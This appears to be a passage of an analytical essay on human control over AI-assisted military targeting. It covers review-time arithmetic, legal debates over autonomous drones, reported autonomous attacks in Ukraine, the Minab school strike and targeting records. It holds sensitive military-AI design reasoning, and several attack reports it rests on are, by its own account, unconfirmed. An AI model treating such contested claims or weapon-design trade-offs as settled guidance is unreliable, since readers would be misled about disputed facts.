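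The table instead starts from the review time and shows how many shifts the reviews would take. The twenty-second figure comes from an Israeli officer, who reported spending that long on each junior target in Gaza, though Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds were probably wrong. The lower daily figure comes from a US Army colonel quoted in Army Times' *US Army leaders say future European fight could mean 1500 targets daily* (2026).

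| Time per target | Targets per eight-hour shift | Shifts for 1,500 targets | Shifts for 3,000 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 1,440 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 minutes | 240 | 6 | 13 |
| 15 minutes | 32 | 47 | 94 |
| 1 hour | 8 | 188 | 375 |

Fifteen minutes leaves little time for each check. For the garage, the officer might spend four minutes on the intelligence reports, four on a recent video, three on the people living nearby, two on alternatives and two on writing down the reasons. A phone call to an analyst would also use up the time for the next target.

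With enough staff, people could review 1,500 targets a day. The colonel called processing that many "beyond the human scope", which may be true of finding and tracking them by hand. Reviewing even 3,000 targets a day, at 15 minutes each, would take 94 eight-hour shifts, or about 132 people working five days a week. In the American exercises with Maven, software let 20 people match the output of a cell of 2,000, and a saving that large should free enough staff for this. If an army doesn't use some of the saving to staff the reviews, it has chosen to leave too little time for them.

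Some planners want that saving. *Redesigning NATO's Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict*, an article on the website of JAPCC, a NATO-linked research centre, proposes raising targeting capacity more than tenfold without adding human targeteers. Unless the software frees them from other work, a tenfold increase would cut a 15-minute review to 90 seconds.

A shortage of new evidence may limit review before a shortage of reviewers does. Filming each of 3,000 targets a day for ten minutes would take 500 hours of drone video, or about 21 drones filming around the clock, not counting flights to and from the area. Tollast and colleagues expect competition for the sensors that confirm targets. An officer with 15 minutes and no new video may spend the time rereading what the system has already used.

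The general wanted to identify 3,000 targets but not to strike them all, so an army could review only those it is about to attack. Reviewing 300 targets for 15 minutes each would take fewer than ten shifts. But then software would determine which 300 targets anyone looked at. Reviewing another 60 from further down the list would add about two shifts and give officers some chance of noticing if the ranking was wrong.

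In the war against Iran, US forces struck about 340 targets a day on average. Reviewing each target for 15 minutes would have required 11 shifts a day, so a high tempo does not by itself rule out careful review. This calculation does not establish whether such reviews took place. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* describes the degree of human oversight over the AI functions as unclear, and Tollast and colleagues note a lack of detailed public data on whether checks in recent operations were sufficient.

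Many of the practitioners Tollast and colleagues interviewed doubted that such rigorous checks were needed. They argued that enemies do not feel bound by the same rules, so slowing one's own side is an unacceptable risk. The team behind Britain's Digital Targeting Web, a project to connect sensors and weapons across the forces, went further and wrote that legal and ethical safeguards "must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". Tollast and colleagues reply that safeguards inherently slow a process.

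The practitioners are right about the individual target, but they overlook the missiles that a review can save. An enemy can transmit false signals to draw fire, and a reviewer who recognises the decoy saves a missile that the army may not be able to replace. A 15-minute delay matters a great deal if the target is a launcher about to drive away, but very little if it is a bridge.

Singh proposes that legal reviews set realistic time standards for assessing a target. An army could set separate standards for bridges, homes and moving vehicles, and use them to limit the number of targets on its list. If 40 reviewers each worked eight hours a day and spent 15 minutes on each target, the limit would be 1,280 targets a day. A commander who wanted more would have to find more reviewers or sign an order shortening the review.

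## Engagement: when the human judgement has to be made

A time standard for reviewing targets helps only if someone sees the target before the weapon hits it. With an autonomous weapon, a person may make the last decision when activating the weapon, hours before it finds anything to attack. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether a person can judge an attack properly at that point and, if not, whether anyone may launch the weapon.

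In a hypothetical case, the enemy is jamming radio signals over a valley. At noon, a commander sends in a drone carrying several small missiles, programmed to search for two hours and attack anything it identifies as a mobile rocket launcher. At 1:20 pm, the drone fires at an object on a farm track that nobody at headquarters chose or knows about.

### Judging every strike at activation

According to the ICRC, the commander must complete the legal assessment at noon. Machines may carry out technical tasks, but people have to determine whether an attack is lawful, and no person takes part after activation. The commander must therefore ensure that every strike that could follow, anywhere in the valley during the two hours, would comply with the law. The assessment must account for changes that the commander can reasonably foresee. If farm workers usually drive home along the track at one o'clock,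 the commander has to allow for them at noon.

The ICRC supports this by treating each engagement as an attack that starts when a person activates the weapon, even if the missile leaves the drone 80 minutes later. It points to the law on landmines, which applies several of the usual rules on attacks from the moment soldiers lay a mine. The comparison is a good one, since a mine also goes off when something matches its profile. But the argument is partly circular, because one of the ICRC's reasons for dating the attack from activation is that only people may make the legal assessment, which is what its critics dispute.

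A better reason to make the judgement before launch is that there may be no later opportunity. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, argues that once an enemy jams a drone, only what people entered before launch remains relevant to liability. The same is true of control, because after the jamming nobody can resolve a question the commander left open.

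The ICRC's test is hard to pass with an opaque system. In its view, a commander who does not know what else in the valley could trigger the drone is launching an indiscriminate attack, comparable to firing blind. The ICRC likewise says that anyone using a guided bomb needs to know whether it steers by GPS or by laser, because false GPS signals can mislead one kind and smoke can block the other's laser. A pilot can look up the guidance method, but a commander who relies on a neural network may have only its test results.

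### Verification after launch

Sari objects that at noon there is no particular object to verify. The commander may know that launchers are lawful targets, but Additional Protocol I requires attackers to verify "the objectives to be attacked", which here means the object on the farm track.

Sari finds the same reading in the treaty's history and in later case law. A 1973 commentary on the draft protocol required identification "in a given case". In the Dragomir Milošević case, appeal judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia looked at who the attackers had targeted in each incident, and rejected an attempt to justify the attacks by the general character of the zones where they took place.

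National manuals also treat verification as a continuing duty. The British manual tells staff to keep reviewing their target lists, and gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective once the unit moves elsewhere. The Norwegian manual requires soldiers who lose sight of a person they mean to attack to identify that person again. Putting a specific building on a list does not complete the duty, so approving a whole category of targets in advance can hardly complete it.

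Sari concludes that nobody can fully meet the duty to verify the target when they activate the weapon. The commander can determine the legal status of launchers as a class, but the drone has to gather information about the object on the track and identify it. The drone therefore does part of the verification, as the radar-hunting Harpy does.

The best reply is that the treaty addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack". These are people, and a machine cannot owe a legal duty or answer for breaching one. Sari can partly answer this because he reads the duty as one of conduct, which requires attackers to do everything feasible but not to be right. A commander who uses a reliable machine for part of the check may have done everything feasible. It is much harder to say this of a commander who chose to do without a person who could have looked at the object before the missile left the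 drone.

In easy cases, the two views lead to nearly the same result. If only launchers can match the profile and only the enemy has launchers in the valley, the commander's judgement at noon in effect covers every possible strike, and the drone only has to find a launcher. The difference matters when a match is uncertain. The ICRC's position then points towards not launching the drone, while Sari's leaves open whether the machine's share of the check is good enough.

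Sari has the better reading of what verification applies to, but it does not save the commander much work at noon. A commander who leaves part of the check to the drone still has to decide beforehand what counts as a launcher, how strong the match must be and what the drone should do in case of doubt. Otherwise there is no standard for judging how well the drone did its part.

### Weighing civilian harm after launch

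A launcher in a quarry and a launcher outside a clinic may both be military objectives, but attacking the one outside the clinic may cause excessive civilian harm. Proportionality applies only to attacks on military objectives, so a commander cannot finish weighing the harm before verifying the target.

The ICRC expects the commander to weigh every possible strike in advance and to count foreseeable indirect harm, such as a hospital losing power. The military advantage may also change during the two hours, for example if the battery runs out of rockets.

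Sari considers three ways to handle proportionality after launch. The force can bring a person back into the decision, delegate the weighing to the machine, or have the machine break off any attack that might harm civilians.

To bring a person back in, the drone sends a picture of the launcher and its surroundings and waits for an answer. The person can then weigh the harm to an actual clinic against the value of an actual launcher, which nobody could do when planning at noon. This requires a radio link and adds a delay. There is no link in the jammed valley, and elsewhere a transmission may reveal the drone's position. If twenty drones find targets in the same minute, one officer has three seconds for each decision, less than the Patriot or Tor crews had.

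If the force lets the drone weigh civilian harm against military advantage, the drone can act without a communications link. It might count the people near the launcher, estimate how many its missile would kill and fire only if the estimate is below a ceiling set by the commander. But the law has no formula for excessive harm, so the commander has to make a value judgement when setting the ceiling. A ceiling of two expected deaths would apply equally to a launcher about to fire on a town and to one that has broken down, although a commander would accept far less risk to civilians in the second case. The drone's camera may also miss a family inside a farmhouse. The ICRC would reject this option in any case.

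Breaking off avoids the weighing. If the attacker expects no harm to civilians or their property, an attack on a military objective cannot be disproportionate. But the force loses targets it could lawfully have attacked. Suppose a fleet of drones finds 40 launchers, ten of them near civilians. The drones detect the civilians near nine of those ten, and wrongly report civilians near six of the other 30. They break off 15 attacks and carry out 25, one of which endangers civilians. Six of the abandoned attacks would have harmed no civilians, and some of the other nine might have been proportionate. An enemy who discovers the rule may also be able to protect launchers by parking them beside houses, although this is unlawful.

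For an opaque system without a link, breaking off is the most defensible of the three, because excessive caution lets a target escape rather than killing civilians. It also requires less of the machine, which only has to detect that civilians may be present, not determine how much their lives should count. Testers would still have to measure how often the machine fails to detect civilians, because a high score for recognising launchers doesn't show this.

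### A duty to decide each case

Lieblich and Benvenisti argue that none of these arrangements would be enough. In *The Obligation to Exercise Discretion in Warfare* (2016), they borrow from administrative law, which governs how officials use their power over individuals. An official with discretion has to consider the case at hand and remain open to making an exception, rather than mechanically apply a rule adopted in advance. Lieblich and Benvenisti argue that a state at war owes a similar duty to the individuals whose lives are at stake. They conclude that autonomous weapons are unlawful because such weapons act on decisions people have already made and so cannot reconsider them.

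The strength of this argument is that it concerns cases nobody foresaw, so it holds even if machines make no more mistakes than soldiers. If the two sides announce a local ceasefire at one o'clock and the crew start to dismantle the launcher, any officer would see a reason to hold fire, but the drone would only detect a launcher that matches its target profile.

An obvious reply is that armies have always committed themselves to attacks in advance. A cruise missile may fly for an hour with nobody able to reconsider the strike, and the law allows soldiers to attack enemy combatants because of their status, without considering each one's circumstances. If deciding in advance were unlawful in itself, many ordinary weapons would be too. Lieblich and Benvenisti could answer that the people who launch a cruise missile at least know which building they chose and why, whereas the commander in the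 valley does not know what the drone will find.

That answer has some merit, but it supports a narrower conclusion than theirs. The objection is strongest if the drone hunts people for many hours where conditions change quickly. It is weak against the Phalanx gun, because no circumstances call for an exception when a missile is heading for a ship, and a few seconds leave little time for a ceasefire. How much can change between the human decision and the strike seems to matter more than whether the weapon is autonomous.

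### Limits set before launch

Wood is more optimistic. He compares the operator of an opaque system to a dog handler, and argues that people can keep control of a system they cannot see into by limiting beforehand where, when and against what types of target it is used.

The best reason for this view is that some limits hold whatever the classifier does. Engineers can write a few lines of ordinary code that disarm the missiles when the drone leaves the valley or when its two hours are up. Anyone with the right training can check that code, and the neural network cannot override it if the engineers have kept the two separate. The positioning equipment still has to work, which jamming can prevent, but that is a familiar problem.

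An example shows how much limits can achieve. Over the two hours, 200 civilian vehicles come into the drone's view, and it wrongly matches 0.5 percent of such vehicles as launchers. If the errors are independent and the drone has enough missiles to attack every match, the chance of at least one wrong attack is:

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

The commander now allows the drone only half the area for a quarter of the time. If the traffic is spread evenly, 25 civilian vehicles come into view:

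1 − 0.995²⁵ ≈ 0.12

The risk of at least one wrong attack falls from about 63 percent to about 12 percent, but the drone is no more accurate than before. If launchers are spread as evenly as the traffic, it will find only an eighth as many of them. Flying eight such missions to make up for this would bring the risk back to 63 percent.

Smaller missions do have two advantages. The commander can choose the half of the valley and the half-hour with the fewest civilians, for example at night when the farm track is empty. Someone also has to reassess the situation before each of the eight launches, and could learn of the ceasefire in time to cancel the next one.

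All of this depends on knowing the false-match rate. The table gives the chance of at least one wrong attack at other rates.

| False-match rate | 200 vehicles in view | 25 vehicles in view |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 18% | 2.5% |
| 0.5% | 63% | 12% |
| 1% | 87% | 22% |
| 5% | More than 99.9% | 72% |

300 tests without an error show only that the error rate is probably below about 1 percent, so the commander should allow for a risk of up to 22 percent on the smaller mission. If snow or a new kind of load on the local lorries raises the rate to 5 percent, the smaller mission is riskier than the larger one was at 0.5 percent, and the commander could not detect the change from headquarters.

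An average error rate can also hide a pattern. Suppose one vehicle in 200 is a milk tanker, and the drone mistakes every milk tanker for a launcher but makes no other mistakes. Its average error rate is still 0.5 percent, but the risk on a given day depends entirely on whether a milk tanker is in the valley. A commander who knew this could call the dairy to check. With an opaque classifier, perhaps nobody knows about the pattern, which is why the handler's advice to keep trying to break the system matters so much here.

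Some limits help even when the rate is unknown. A drone with two missiles can make at most two wrong attacks. Keeping civilians out of the area, for example with barriers, protects them whatever the rate is. According to the ICRC, almost all autonomous weapons in use have a human supervisor who can intervene, and many are fixed in place. The drone in the valley has none of these safeguards.

A target's legal status may also change between activation and the strike, and limiting the types of target addresses this source of error. This is one reason the ICRC would let these weapons attack only objects that are military objectives by nature. Another is that such objects are easier to tell from civilian ones. An enemy submarine's sonar signature is unlikely to resemble a merchant ship's, whereas a utility truck full of soldiers looks much like one full of fleeing civilians.

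People are the hardest case because a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look to a sensor much like one about to raise it. Even the white flag is ambiguous, since some states regard it as surrender and others only as a wish to talk. The ICRC warns that if a force used many autonomous weapons against soldiers and the weapons could not recognise surrender or injury, it might breach the ban on denying quarter, which forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

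Limits of any kind determine which objects the drone may attack, but not which it should attack first. If it has two missiles and there are five launchers in the valley, it may use both missiles on the first two launchers it detects, while the battery the commander most wanted to destroy is behind the next hill. Limits can keep an opaque weapon to permissible targets if its error rate is low and well known. To control which of those targets the drone attacks first, the commander would also have to give it an order of priority that it can apply.

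### Close control by default

In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control* (2020), Amoroso and Tamburrini propose that a person should normally choose or approve each target, and that states should agree on exceptions for particular weapons and uses. A defence against incoming missiles could be an exception, with a person supervising it and able to veto an attack. They want human control so that someone can stop the weapon when it malfunctions, someone is accountable for what it does, and a moral agent makes decisions about life and death.

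The proposed default of close control rightly puts the burden of proof on the force that wants to launch. Nobody knows in advance how often a classifier will err in a valley where no one has tested it. Wood's approach lets a confident commander launch anyway. With the default, the force would first have to show that its weapon belongs to a class for which states have accepted less control, and uncertainty would count against the launch.

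The main objection to the default rule is that it is least practical where commanders most want autonomy. In the jammed valley, nobody can approve each target, so the rule would keep the drone on the ground. The commander might then shell the valley with artillery, which could kill more civilians. States under attack would press for an exception for jammed areas, and since jamming is common in modern war, that exception could leave the rule with little effect. The UN group, which works by consensus, would also take a long time to agree on exceptions.

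A person can approve an attack without controlling it, as the Patriot shootdowns and the 20-second checks in Gaza suggest. If a policy of close control by default requires only that someone press a button, it protects civilians less than limiting an autonomous weapon to a half-hour mission over an empty road.

The default is still a sound starting point if states base the exceptions on the conditions that make prior judgement possible: stable target status, few or no civilians in the area, a short period and a tested error rate. An exception for "defensive" weapons or for jammed areas would be based on why a force wants autonomy, which does not establish that the commander can foresee what the weapon will do.

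### Autonomous attacks in Ukraine

Both sides in Ukraine have strong reason to want such exceptions, because each jams the other's drones. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, until recently the two armies had used machine vision on a large scale only for the final stage of an attack. An operator chooses a target, and the drone locks on and follows it. The ICRC does not count this as an autonomous weapon, because a person has selected the target. Two reported attacks went beyond this use of machine vision.

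The earlier one is a Ukrainian test near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, around the middle of 2024. It became public in June 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* describes ten quadcopters that flew to the front in what their maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, called "Terminator mode". The drones searched an area and attacked what they found. Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* adds that the drones sent back no video and that his company has not repeated the trial.

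Castellanos-Jankiewicz treats the test as fact and writes that at least two soldiers died. The evidence does not justify that much confidence, because it comes from one man, who makes drones and may benefit from the publicity. ntv's *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026), a German news report, presents the test as the manufacturer's claim. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test and is unlikely to, since its official position is that it does not field weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. The drones had no data link, so any confirmation of the deaths had to come from another source, such as a separate reconnaissance drone. The test is plausible, because the technology was within reach by 2024, but it remains unconfirmed.

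If Kokhanovskyy's account is right, the limit on area was almost the only thing that determined what the drones attacked. A profile of "everything" in an area does not exclude a wounded soldier, a medic or someone trying to surrender. The people who launched the drones could have met the ICRC's test only if they knew that no such person was there or would appear before the drones struck, which is very hard to know about a trench line in battle.

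The better-documented attack took place in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city near the front, on 6 July 2026. A Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station and killed three civilians: Oleksii Svirin, Roman Karpii and Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), operators had directed the drone towards the station, and its software was meant to choose the final target once it arrived. Ukrainian specialists say its makers had trained it to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a nearby building and never reached the tanks. Kateryna Bondar of the think tank CSIS called these the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with an autonomous system.

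The deaths are well established, but the evidence that the drone chose its own target is less complete. Meduza reports that Ukrainian investigators found the drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The investigators also found that the drone that killed the three civilians flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals, and that the drones contained Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian officials say the module in the drone that struck the city was unencrypted and held terrain images and code showing which kinds of target the system had learned to attack.

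The missing antennas are good evidence that nobody was steering the drone, but they don't show that it selected a target, because a drone that flies to fixed coordinates needs no antenna either. The camera and terrain images don't show this either, since a drone can use them only to navigate. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study of Russian autonomous weapons by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, points out that American Tomahawk missiles were already navigating by matching images of the ground in the 1980s.

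The main evidence that the drone selected its own target is therefore the code, and the people who examined it work for or with one side in the war. New York Times reporters photographed the modules in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed that the pictures showed its product, but the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians. Meduza and The Insider both rely on the New York Times investigation, so their reports add little evidence. Autonomous selection is the most likely explanation, but outside experts would need access to that drone's module to confirm this or rule it out.

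The same caution applies to The Insider's report that Ukrainian military intelligence found a Jetson Orin in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom. The module could run software that selects targets, but finding it does not prove that the missile had such software. However, there is evidence that both sides are testing autonomous weapons. Ukrainian officials say that Russia has been trying out autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has said that Ukrainian forces are testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently. His statement is consistent with the official Ukrainian position only if testing a weapon against real targets does not count as fielding it.

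According to the published account, the drone that killed the three people in Zaporizhzhia hit the wrong place because it could not avoid a building. A perfect detector of propane tanks would have made no difference. The ICRC's demand that users consider every foreseeable outcome at activation, including malfunctions, fits this case well. Anyone who sends an experimental drone with no communications link to a petrol station in a city can foresee that it may come down among civilians.

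Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim", but they also selected the place. A petrol station is ordinarily a civilian object, and if this one was making no effective contribution to the Russians' enemy at the time, the attack was unlawful before the drone took off, whichever tank it selected. A person watching through the camera might have prevented the crash but would not have made the target lawful.

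Because humans chose the place, the drone is also harder to classify legally. Russia could argue that it falls outside the UN group's description of a lethal autonomous weapon because the tanks at one named station are a specific group of targets and Russian operators chose the hour of launch. If that argument succeeded, rules based on the description would not cover this attack.

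## After the strike: finding out whether anyone was in control

The investigators in Zaporizhzhia took a computer module out of the wreckage, but when software only recommends a target, the missile contains no evidence of the software's role. To find out whether anyone controlled such an attack, investigators need records from headquarters, many of which exist only if someone decided beforehand to keep them.

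### What investigators have to reconstruct

Suppose a missile has hit a clinic that a targeting system misidentified as a barracks and recommended as a target. Investigators have to reconstruct what the approving officer saw and how the recommendation reached the screen.

| Record | What it helps to establish | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Whether the army had tested the model it was using | A copy of the model, if the supplier has since replaced it |
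| Inputs | Whether the system had old, false or incomplete data | The original entry, if staff have since updated the database |
| Threshold and ranking weights | Whether the clinic made the list only because someone changed a setting | The weights, if a neural network does the ranking and has no separate ones |
| Alternatives shown | Whether the officer could have picked another target | Candidates that the system left off the list |
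| Time taken | Whether the officer had time to check the evidence | Whether anyone read the file while it was open |
| Approver and reason | Who decided, and what they believed they were attacking | The reason, if the screen has only an "approve" button |

An army can keep most of these records even if nobody can follow the model's calculations, because a program can still store its settings, its inputs and the contents of the screen. At 2 gigabytes per target, records for all 13,000 targets the White House counted in Iran would take up 26 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives.

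Even a full log of an opaque neural network's calculations would not explain why its inputs led to its output. Investigators can partly make up for this by rerunning the case with the saved model and inputs, changing one input at a time. If the clinic scores 91 with a ten-year-old photograph and 12 with a current one, the old photograph made the difference. If it scores 90 with both, the fault lies in the model or in some other input. Language models can give different answers to identical inputs, so the army also has to save the original answer, and investigators have to rerun the case many times.

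If the army never decided who counted as an "operative", investigators can replay a case and establish the dead man's score, the threshold and that an officer spent forty seconds on his file. They would still be unable to say whether the system malfunctioned, because they would have no standard to judge its output against.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, at least one US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city near the Strait of Hormuz. The Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) describes teachers phoning parents to collect their children after news came that Tehran was being bombed. The school stood in the same walled compound as a Revolutionary Guard base. The building had once been part of the base, but the Iranians had fenced it off and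 turned it into a school more than a decade earlier.

Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian harm, puts the number of dead between 157 and 168, and Iranian state media reported 168. The lower figure is better supported because Airwars has named all 157 people, of whom 123 were children aged 13 or younger.

The United States has not formally accepted responsibility for the strike, although the evidence that it was responsible is strong. A preliminary military assessment found the US at fault, according to an unnamed official quoted in OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). In September, a UN fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that US forces carried out the strike. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), an article for the campaigning site Antiwar.com, adds that the mission rejected the possibility that the school was hit by accident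 during an attack on the base next door. If that is right, the missiles hit their intended target, and the mistake was in identifying the building.

Several accounts agree that the planners used old information, which still listed the building as a military site. A US official told the Associated Press that an analyst had identified it as a school as early as seven years before, but that too few intelligence and military staff knew this. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, dates the analyst's note to 2019 and attributes the failure partly to computer systems that did not exchange data. Intelligence officers are supposed to check old target data against newer imagery, according to *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times report carried in the Oman Observer.

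A more serious allegation, made to CNN by unnamed sources, is that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was severely out of date. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that two of the sources gave the reason as "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) repeats CNN's account, so it is not independent confirmation.

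Wes Bryant, a former official in the Pentagon's office for protecting civilians, told the Associated Press that staff there knew the no-strike list was out of date, and that cuts under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had stopped the office's work to update it. His account helps explain the error but does not prove that the cuts caused it, because the building had been wrongly classified for years before Hegseth took office.

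Even the reason for the attack is unclear. Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) reports that the UN mission found US forces had relied on insufficiently verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. CNN's sources say the building was wrongly listed as part of a naval base. Both accounts could be true, but they involve different checks. An officer would have had to find out where the commander was that morning, whereas a recent photograph might have been enough to check the building's listing. A written reason for the approval would show which check the officer should have made.

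The UN mission found reasonable grounds to conclude that the US had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It found that US forces had acted recklessly, "being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, and the mission had to infer what the planners knew without their records. Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, reports that the mission wrote to Washington three times and received no reply. If the database warnings existed and commanders bypassed them, the log of them would be much better evidence of recklessness than anything the mission could obtain.

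### An investigation that few people can read

The US military normally assesses the results of a strike in three phases. According to Cohen's sources, analysts completed the first two within a week and found that the US was responsible. The Defense Intelligence Agency usually carries out the third, a full review of the imagery and other intelligence, but nobody had ordered it by early July. The sources also said that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, had "locked down" what investigators learned from interviews and let only a handful of officers see it.

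A US official gave Cohen a different explanation, saying that an independent inquiry led by an officer from outside Central Command was meant to replace the third phase. The official said the officer's findings had reached the command in April, but that the failures went back years and needed further examination. In May, the head of Central Command said the investigation was "coming to an end", as Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reported. The government had still not released the findings by 17 September, according to the Associated Press's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026).

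A failure that goes back seven years takes longer to investigate than a mistake made on the day of the strike. This could justify a late final report, but it could not justify withholding the interviews from commanders who were still using the same databases to launch strikes. An army could avoid the problem by sending a copy of every targeting record to an inspector outside the command. The inspector could then warn other units that a whole class of files was out of date without revealing the secret parts.

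### Whether AI played a part

The military has confirmed using "a variety of advanced AI tools" in the Iran campaign, according to Common Dreams' *Did US Military Rely on AI Targeting for Bombing of Iranian School?* (2026). Press reports that the Maven Smart System suggested targets, even if correct, do not establish that it suggested the school. More than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth what part AI had played in selecting targets, and the Oman Observer reports that military investigators examined the same question.

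The best available evidence points to human error. Unnamed sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* attribute the mistake to people. Semafor adds that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new images. Software compares images well, so a program that checked each file against the latest image might have prevented the strike.

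AI may still have played a part even if people were to blame. Maven may have copied the old entry from a database onto a list, passing on a human mistake and perhaps making it look freshly checked. The pace of the campaign may also have mattered, because staff who have to supply more than 1,000 targets for the first day may come under pressure to skip a check that takes an hour. Both explanations are plausible, but nobody has published evidence for either. The log of where the school's entry came from, and who or what moved it forward, could settle whether Maven passed on the mistake.

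The strike was part of the context when witnesses spoke to members of Congress in Washington on 16 September 2026, the day before the UN mission announced its findings. They warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control as AI takes a larger part in identifying and recommending targets, because people have less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Their concern extended beyond weapons that select and attack targets themselves.

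The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts, and none representing the Pentagon. People at the hearing could therefore ask what happened at Minab, but nobody there could produce the records to answer. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) examines laws on military AI that members of Congress have proposed this year. A duty to keep targeting records would fit well in such a law.

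### The death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

The same uncertainty surrounds an earlier American strike. On 2 February 2024, US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in response to a drone attack that killed three American soldiers in Jordan. One of the strikes in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi.

Later that month, Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped find targets for those strikes. Moore said people checked what the software found. Central Command had also tried a program that recommended the order of attack and which weapon to use, and Moore said it frequently did worse than people.

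Moore's statement covers the whole round of strikes, so it does not establish whether software flagged the place where al-Rawi died. Suppose computer vision found 30 of the 85 targets and analysts found the rest. Without a record of which were which, officials could not tell al-Rawi's family whether AI had played a part, even if they wanted to. Central Command also could not compare the error rates of the two groups, so it could not find out whether the software made its strikes more or less accurate.

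### Errors that begin before the decision to fire

The old entry for the Minab school fits a pattern that researchers had noticed years earlier. In *Redefining Human Control* (2018), a study for the US research organisation CNA, Larry Lewis drew on real operations to criticise the debate on autonomous weapons for concentrating on the final decision to fire. In the cases he used, people had made that decision and civilians had still died, often because someone had misidentified the target earlier and the person who fired relied on it. Lewis concluded that human control has to extend across the whole targeting process.

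Before a strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021, American analysts watched a white Toyota for about eight hours because they suspected the driver of preparing a bomb attack. They took his ordinary stops and the containers he loaded as further signs of it. He worked for an American aid organisation, and the containers held water. The missile killed him and nine other civilians. An Air Force review blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret evidence as support for what one already believes. An extra approval before the launch would probably have changed little, because the approver would have received the same mistaken account.

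Later evidence supports Lewis on when these mistakes begin, but makes it harder to say how common they are. In 2021, the New York Times reporter Azmat Khan published an investigation of more than 1,300 Pentagon assessments of reported civilian casualties. The documents attributed only 4 percent of cases to misidentification, but at the sites the newspaper visited, it was a major factor in 17 percent of incidents, which accounted for nearly a third of the dead and injured. The sites were not a random sample, so the 17 percent may not hold for all strikes. The gap is still large enough to suggest that the military's files understate how often misidentification occurs, and a model trained or tested on them would reproduce that error.

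### Who answers for the error

After a wrong strike, the last person to approve it is the easiest to find, because the log records that officer's name. The earlier mistakes may be spread over several offices and years. In 2019, the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, and a human operator can similarly absorb the blame for a system they barely controlled.

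At Minab, the last person to approve the strike may have seen a file that described a naval site and had no way to know it was wrong. Punishing that officer would not correct the database. It could also lead other officers to protect themselves by asking for more signatures, which would add no evidence.

Many military lawyers reply that the law already holds commanders responsible. Commanders are liable for their own orders, and under the doctrine of command responsibility they are also liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or had reason to know of them and did not take feasible steps to prevent or punish them. On this view, it makes no difference whether a bad target came from an analyst or a program. A commander who fields an untested system, lowers a threshold or tells staff to ignore warnings can be held responsible for that decision.

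The Minab case supports this view. If Cohen's sources are right, identifiable people chose to bypass the warnings, and the algorithm's opacity does not excuse them.

Command responsibility applies only if a subordinate committed a crime, and an honest mistake is usually not a crime, even when it kills a hundred children. A program cannot commit a crime either, so if the software made the error and everyone acted in good faith, there may be no crime for the commander to answer for. The commander may still be at fault for using the software carelessly, but a prosecutor would have to prove recklessness or intent.

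The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that gross failures to verify a target can be evidence of such a state of mind. It says the failures at Minab were so apparent that it would be hard to argue that those responsible had not at least accepted the risk. The argument is strong for a building that anyone could have looked up in satellite images, but weaker for an opaque classifier with a fault that no test had revealed, because the commander could truthfully say that nobody knew about it.

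Records can change who is legally responsible as well as who gets the blame. A commander who signs an order to use ten-year-old files after an on-screen warning cannot later plead ignorance. For the same reason, commanders may prefer software that gives no warnings, so they should not decide what the software records.

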